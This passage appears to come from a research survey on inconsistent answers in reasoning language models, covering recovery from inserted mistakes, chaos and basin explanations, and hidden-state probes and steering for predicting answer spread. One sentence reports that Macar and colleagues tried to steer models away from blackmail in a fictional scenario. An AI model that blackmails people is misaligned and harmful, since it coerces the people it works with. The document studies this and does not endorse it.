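| Model | One wrong step | Five wrong steps | Expected if each did the same harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 99.8% | 99.1% | 99.0% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 95.0% | 88.1% | 77% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 63.4% | 45.6% | 10% |

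The expected figures are the one-step accuracy raised to the fifth power. The two smaller models did far better than that, perhaps because they fail on the same problems each time. These results show no sign that each mistake makes the next one more damaging.

Recovery depended mostly on the model that continued the reasoning. When the reasoning was disturbed 30% of the way through, QwQ-32B was robust on 97% of the problems after taking over from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, nearly as many as when it continued its own text. The smaller model was robust on 67% after taking over from QwQ-32B, compared with 65% when it continued its own text.

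Models have more trouble recovering from a disturbance at the very start of their reasoning than from a later one. In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025), five small reasoning models recovered from a long distraction 44% to 89% of the time when it came at the start, and 62% to 98% of the time when it came later. When the distraction comes later, the model has some of its own work to return to.

These recovery rates probably overstate how well models correct their own mistakes. Von Recum and colleagues had another model write the wrong steps, and Macar and colleagues found that models often ignore or overwrite sentences they would not have written. When Macar and colleagues tried to steer models away from blackmail in a fictional scenario, sentences from other sources had almost no effect, while sentences sampled from the model itself had much larger effects. The recovery tests also used problems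 that every model could already solve, whereas inconsistent errors arise mainly on problems that a model only sometimes solves.

The effects of "Wait" suggest the same difference. Adding it after the start of unrelated reasoning raised robustness by up to 21 percentage points on the logic problems. Adding it after a wrong step raised robustness by less than one point, and in Jeon's failed runs it had almost no effect. Text about another subject is much easier to notice than a plausible mistake.

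### Testing the explanations

If small disturbances grow quickly throughout a run, the final answer should stay sensitive to random choices until near the end. Suppose a run follows x → 4x(1−x) with random noise of about one millionth at every step, and its answer depends on whether x ends above 0.5. Such noise takes about 20 steps to grow to full size, so restarts give an even mix of answers, and the curve stays flat at 50%, until about the last 20 steps.

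The level at which a curve flattens is therefore more informative than the fact that it flattens. Many of the measured curves settle close to 0% or 100% well before the end, which is evidence against uniform chaos in the answers. This doesn't rule out chaos in the wording, because a run can keep shifting between different ways of reaching the same answer.

If runs fall into basins, they should move sharply and then stay at one answer for a long stretch. The OLMo run, the failed Qwen3 runs and the 98% of continuations that kept a correct answer all fit this. The gradual effect of hints fits less well, as do the 12 points where continuations kept a correct answer only half the time. The strength of any basins depends on training. In *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind*, two continuations of the same run gave the same answer 63% of the time after reinforcement learning, compared with about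 5% for the base model.

Compounding without repair can also produce a sharp fall. If a run has 1,000 steps and each has a 0.07% chance of an uncorrectable mistake, its chance of success starts at about 50%, rises to 70% after 500 correct steps, and drops to zero at the first such mistake. This view is distinct in that the fall is permanent. Models recovered from most inserted mistakes, so compounding without repair fails as a general account. However, the failed Qwen3 runs are consistent with it, and we can't tell from a curve that falls and stays low whether the run entered a basin or the model made a mistake it never found.

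The ordinary-uncertainty view does not predict when a run should settle on an answer, because the initial spread of answers could resolve at any point. Its simplest version, in which a model picks an answer at the start and nothing later matters, does not fit runs that fork halfway through. But the martingale property means that even a complete account of those forks would not explain why the answers to one question are more spread out at the start than the answers to another.

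### Forking points and length

Nobody seems to have directly measured how the number of forks changes as reasoning gets longer. Researchers would need to know this to connect forks with the finding that errors become less consistent with length. The closest evidence comes from *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026), which asked models for an immediate answer after each reasoning step. In about half of the multiple-choice examples the answer never changed, and in the rest it changed few times relative to the number of steps. These forced answers can miss a fork, though, because a model may already be following a particular method without yet having the result.

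The number of large forks can't keep growing in proportion to length. The squared changes in one answer's curve add up to at most 0.25 on average, and a change of 25 points contributes 0.0625 to that total. A sampled run therefore has at most four such changes on average, whether it has 500 tokens or 50,000. If the answer starts at 90%, the limit is 1.4. A particular run can have more, as the OLMo run may have done, but others must have fewer.

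A useful experiment would match questions by their initial spread of answers and compare those that prompt short reasoning with those that prompt long reasoning. Matching fixes the total variance, so any remaining difference would be in whether longer chains settle on an answer later, or whether they reach it through many small changes instead of a few large ones. Restarting at every sentence with about 200 samples would be enough to detect moderate forks, but would take a lot of compute on chains of several thousand tokens.

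## Whether internal signals predict inconsistent answers

Restarting a run hundreds of times shows how much its answers vary, but only after the model has generated all of them. If something inside the model causes the inconsistency, researchers should be able to measure it in the hidden states and predict which questions or runs will vary. Hidden states contain many signals that help predict a run's outcome, but these usually indicate whether the answer will be right rather than whether repeated answers will agree.

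### How to test a signal

A fair test would have four steps:

1. Generate several independent runs per question, stop each one partway and record the signal.
2. Continue each run many times with new random draws and measure the spread of the final answers.
3. On some of the questions, fit a rule that predicts the spread from reasoning length, question difficulty and token entropy (how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens).
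4. Add the signal to the rule and check whether it predicts the spread better on the remaining questions.

A convenient measure of spread is the variance from the squared-error version of error-incoherence. If p_k is the share of answer k, then

spread = 1 − Σ_k p_k²

The test needs several runs per question because restarts from one point show only the uncertainty that remains at that point. Suppose that by the midpoint, half of a model's runs have settled on A and half on B. Restarts from the midpoint of any one run have a spread of 0, but fresh runs have a spread of 0.5. A signal could predict the spread of restarts perfectly and still be no use for predicting the spread of fresh runs, which is used to calculate error-incoherence.

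Difficulty is hard to control for because a model's success rate partly determines the spread of its answers. But the same success rate can produce very different spreads. On a question with four options, a model that is right 10% of the time has a spread of 0.18 if its wrong answers all match and 0.72 if they are evenly divided among the other three options. Among questions with the same success rate, a useful signal therefore has to predict whether the wrong answers will agree.

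### StALT measures movement within a run

Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, propose a signal that needs no training. They call it StALT, for Spatiotemporal Amplitude of Latent Transition. At each layer, they measure how far the hidden state moves from one token to the next. They then average these movements over the layers, giving more weight to layers that change the current token's hidden state most:

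StALT = average over tokens t of Σ_l w(t, l) × |h(t, l) − h(t−1, l)|

h(t, l) is the hidden state of token t at layer l. The weights w(t, l) are proportional to exp(|h(t, l) − h(t, l−1)|) and sum to one for each token. For example, suppose a model has two layers, which change the current token's hidden state by 1 and 3. The hidden states at those layers differ from the previous token's by 2 and 6. The weights are 0.12 and 0.88, so the token contributes about 5.5, whereas an unweighted average would give 4.

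They tested five reasoning models and two others on school mathematics, MATH-500, GPQA's hardest subset, and both the science and non-science parts of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Correct runs by reasoning models tended to have higher StALT. Each score below is the chance that the measure ranks a random correct run above a random incorrect one. Lower length and entropy count as signs of a correct answer.

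| Model | MATH-500: StALT | Length | Token entropy | GPQA: StALT | Length | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.57 |

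StALT beats token entropy in all ten comparisons but beats length in only four. It still helped to separate right from wrong answers when Furuya and Tanimura compared Qwen3-4B's runs of similar length on MATH-500, so it isn't merely a substitute for length. But these comparisons pool different questions, so StALT could be lower on wrong answers because it is lower on hard questions. Comparing right and wrong runs on the same question would remove that possibility.

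StALT is also computed from a finished run. In the small Qwen3 model where Furuya and Tanimura first noticed the pattern, the difference between right and wrong runs appeared mostly near the end, when the answer may already be fixed. A version computed from the first half of each run would be a better forecast.

In other experiments, Furuya and Tanimura changed the model or the prompt and measured the effect on StALT. Switching on Qwen3-4B's thinking mode raised both StALT and accuracy. But when they put more of a worked solution in the prompt, accuracy rose while StALT fell among both the right and the wrong runs. Training the model on the solutions also lowered StALT while slightly improving accuracy. So a low value doesn't always mean a bad run, and they say they have not isolated a causal mechanism.

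None of this tests how much runs differ from each other. StALT, like the step-size ratio used for latent reasoning, measures only how much a single run moves. Five runs that reach the same wrong answer could each have low StALT and together have a spread of 0.

### Switching between persistent states

Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, instead look for a few modes of reasoning that a model moves between. They record the hidden state at the end of each sentence and use a small neural network to compress it into a shorter vector z. They then assume that each sentence belongs to one of K hidden modes, each with its own rule for the next vector:

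z_{t+1} = A_s z_t + b_s + noise

Here s is the current mode, and a table gives the probability of moving from each mode to every other. With only one mode, this would be an ordinary straight-line rule, like x → 0.5x + 1 but with noise and more dimensions.

They compared four reasoning models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters with their base models on two sets of school mathematics problems, MATH-500 and MMLU-Pro. A predictor with a handful of modes predicted the next vector better than a single linear rule did, but it did worse than the single rule when they shuffled the sentences. The modes therefore seem to capture something about the order of reasoning.

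Another of their tests is less persuasive. Randomly reassigning the modes made the predictions much worse, which they interpret as evidence that the modes are real. But their method uses the whole run to assign each sentence a mode, including the later vectors that the mode is supposed to predict, so reassigning the modes would almost inevitably make the predictions somewhat worse.

In all four pairs, the reasoning model's moves between modes were further from random than the base model's. Despite the paper's title, the reasoning models' modes were not consistently more persistent. The 8-billion-parameter Llama reasoning model had a 0.82 chance of staying in the same mode from one sentence to the next, against 0.70 for its base model, so its average stay was about 5.6 sentences instead of 3.3. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the chance was 0.77, against 0.78 for its base model.

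This approach mainly tries to predict the model's next hidden state, not its answer. Its modes partly match stages of reasoning that another language model labelled, so two runs could pass through the same modes in the same order and still reach different answers.

Harrasse and colleagues also used the modes to predict correctness. They generated four partial runs, each up to a quarter of the token budget, and scored them partly by how much time each spent in modes associated with failure. They continued only the highest-scoring one, added some new runs and chose a final answer. This method beat majority voting in 11 of 12 settings, by 4.5 percentage points on average across all 12. The largest gain, 12.5 points, came in a setting where the accuracy of majority voting had a standard deviation of 21.7 points. The comparison doesn't show that the hidden states were necessary, because ranking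 the partial runs by length or token entropy might have worked too.

### Probes that predict disagreement from the prompt

Other researchers have trained probes to predict disagreement itself. A probe is a simple classifier or regression that estimates a quantity from a hidden state. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) committed to their main hypotheses in advance. They sampled ten answers per question from five Qwen2.5 models and measured semantic entropy, which is high when the answers differ in meaning. Their probes took the hidden state at the last token of the prompt as input and predicted whether a question's entropy would be above the median for its group.

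The best layer's probe scored between 0.78 and 0.94 on factual questions and between 0.68 and 0.75 on GSM8K, on the same scale as before. Before it starts writing, the model therefore seems to contain some information about how much its answers will vary.

But a classifier that used only which words appeared in the question did nearly as well on factual questions, scoring 0.67 to 0.89. In 9 of the 11 factual settings, the probe at the earliest layer where it became useful did no better than this word classifier. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the early signal may reflect the wording of the question rather than anything the model has computed about its own knowledge.

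The mathematics result is more promising, since the word classifier scored only 0.50 to 0.63 on GSM8K. But the study counted only settings where at least one layer beat the word classifier, and the quoted scores come from the best of 21 depths. Each evaluation had at most about 100 questions, so a score of 0.72 has a standard error of roughly 0.05. None of the five models was trained for long reasoning.

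Asking a model how confident it is would be simpler, but Ghosh and colleagues found that its stated confidence depended heavily on the wording of the request. Confidence given on a scale of 0 to 100 had a correlation of only 0.13 with confidence expressed in words such as "certain" or "mostly guessing".

In *Is Discrete Difficulty Sufficient?*, Yeom, Park and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on 7,500 mathematics problems to predict, from the prompt alone, the entropy of 40 sampled answers. They used the prediction to decide how many answers to sample. When the predicted entropy matches an even split between two answers, for example, the method samples about 8 answers instead of 40. This used up to 77% fewer tokens, with similar accuracy in most settings.

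The saving is useful in practice, but it is weak evidence that the probe detects inconsistency itself. Yeom and colleagues treat entropy as a measure of difficulty, and the predicted entropy rose with the problems' labelled difficulty. A probe that detected only difficulty would also assign more samples to the problems where answers vary.

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, separated two kinds of difficulty, using competition problems with difficulty ratings based on students' results. From the prompt, their probes could recover both the rating and a model's success rate over repeated runs. For GPT-OSS-20B, the rank correlation with the human rating was about 0.83 at every level of reasoning effort. With the model's own success rate, it fell as effort increased:

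| Predictor of success rate | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state probe | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Words in the question | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Length of the question | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

The probe outperformed both simpler predictors, so it used information beyond the question's length and vocabulary. The weaker correlation at higher effort could mean that more of the outcome depended on what happens during reasoning, as the dynamical explanations require. But the success rates came from only five runs per question, and they vary little when a model solves most problems. Either could weaken the correlation without any change in the dynamics.

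### Signals from the middle of a run

Prompt probes can't show what happens once reasoning begins. *Are language models aware of the road not taken?* (Zur, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the test described above. Zur and colleagues restarted Llama-3.2-3B from successive tokens of its answers to ten multiple-choice mathematics questions, then trained a probe to predict, from the hidden state at each token, what share of the restarted runs would reach each final answer.

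Their loss measures the gap between the predicted and actual shares, and 0 is a perfect match. The probe's loss was 0.11, compared with 0.85 for always predicting the most common answer. To test whether the text so far was enough to make these predictions, they also trained a probe on Gemma-2-2B's hidden states for the same text, and its loss was 0.19. Llama's own states therefore seem to add information about which answers Llama will reach, though part of the difference could come from how well each model processes mathematical text.

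This is a good control, but the test is small. Zur and colleagues held out token positions rather than whole questions. Neighbouring tokens usually have similar answer shares, so a probe can do well by interpolating between training positions in the same run. They also didn't compare the probe with reasoning length or token entropy.

In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) used stronger baselines and much more data. They ran Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on hard mathematics problems and restarted the incorrect runs from many points to estimate the chance of still reaching the right answer. They were therefore predicting success rather than how much the answers varied.

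Their main probe, which predicted whether a run would be correct, scored 0.81 for both models. A classifier using eleven features of the text, such as how often the model backtracked, scored 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. The researchers had decided beforehand to credit the hidden states only if the probe beat the classifier by at least 0.05, which it did not do for either model.

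At the end of incorrect runs, the same probe more often wrongly rated a run as probably correct if it had become unrecoverable partway through. For the larger model, it gave this rating to 81% of these runs, compared with 47% of the incorrect runs that stayed recoverable throughout. A second probe, which read the same hidden states but was trained differently, ranked the two kinds of run in the opposite order. What a probe seems to show about failure can therefore depend on its training, so the first result may not mean that the probe partly detects how firmly a run has settled.

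Subhnil and colleagues also tried to find the step at which a run became unrecoverable. This step usually came around 70% to 75% of the way through, so a simple rule could estimate its position as a fixed fraction of the run's length. On 2,289 runs by the smaller model, a probe trained to find the step did not beat this rule in any of ten attempts. Averaging several probes did beat it under one of two training schemes, so the hidden states may contain some information about where the step occurs. The labels were noisy because they came from only 4 to 16 restarts per point.

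### Changing the signal while keeping the question fixed

Even a probe that passed every baseline might be reading a symptom. Hard questions could produce both the signal and the scattered answers, as the ordinary-uncertainty view would predict. To find out whether the signal affects the answers, an experimenter has to change it on the same question:

1. Stop a run partway and sample many continuations.
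2. Return to the same point, push the hidden state along the direction that predicts spread, and sample again.
3. Repeat with pushes of different sizes, in the opposite direction and in random directions.
4. Compare the spread and the accuracy.

The question and the preceding text stay the same, so differences in difficulty can't explain a change in spread. The random directions are needed because any large enough push can damage the model and scatter its answers. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) includes such a control in experiments that push a model towards "yes" or "no" throughout the chain of thought and compare the results with those of pushes in random directions at right angles to the original.

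G. and Lindsey (2026) show in *From Simulation to Enaction* that a signal can be easy to read from a model's hidden states but have little effect when changed. In Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, they could read the entropy of the next token from the hidden states, but pushing those states towards higher or lower entropy barely changed it. They could also easily read a signal for surprise, which measures how unlikely the latest token was. Pushing this signal up raised the entropy of the next token, and pushing it down lowered it. These effects on the next token do not necessarily change the spread of answers.

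Zur and colleagues steered final answers using the average difference between the hidden states of runs that ended in a chosen answer and runs that ended in other answers. They added this difference to the model's hidden states at one token and every later one. In their main example, steering often produced the chosen answer when it began before the model wrote the word "loss", but almost never when it began afterward. Across that run, steering worked better where the chosen answer was already more likely (correlation 0.57). This fits the idea that runs become harder to redirect once they settle, but the steering analysis covered only four questions.

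Steering towards one answer also has no consistent effect on spread. If steering moves the shares of two answers from 80% and 20% to an even split, the spread rises from 0.32 to 0.5. If it continues until the shares are 20% and 80%, the spread falls back to 0.32. Steering with a signal for inconsistency itself should raise the spread on many questions, whichever answer was more common beforehand.

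*U-Space* has a more suitable kind of signal. In its experiments, pushing the hidden states towards ambiguity during reasoning made the model less confident about the targeted passage. Lower confidence within a run does not necessarily mean that answers vary more between runs. Similarly, the pushes along the repetition coordinate described earlier changed how repetitive the text was, not how much answers varied.

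*Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) samples continuations from one point in the reasoning, with and without a short added phrase, and compares the success rate and entropy of the answers. This measures the right outcome, but the experiment needed here would change the hidden state instead of adding a phrase. No published study seems to have done this with a signal for answer spread and controls for difficulty.

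A positive result would give researchers a way to make answers less consistent. To explain why long chains of thought have less consistent errors, they would also have to show that the signal is stronger in longer reasoning and that holding it steady weakens the rise in error-incoherence with length.
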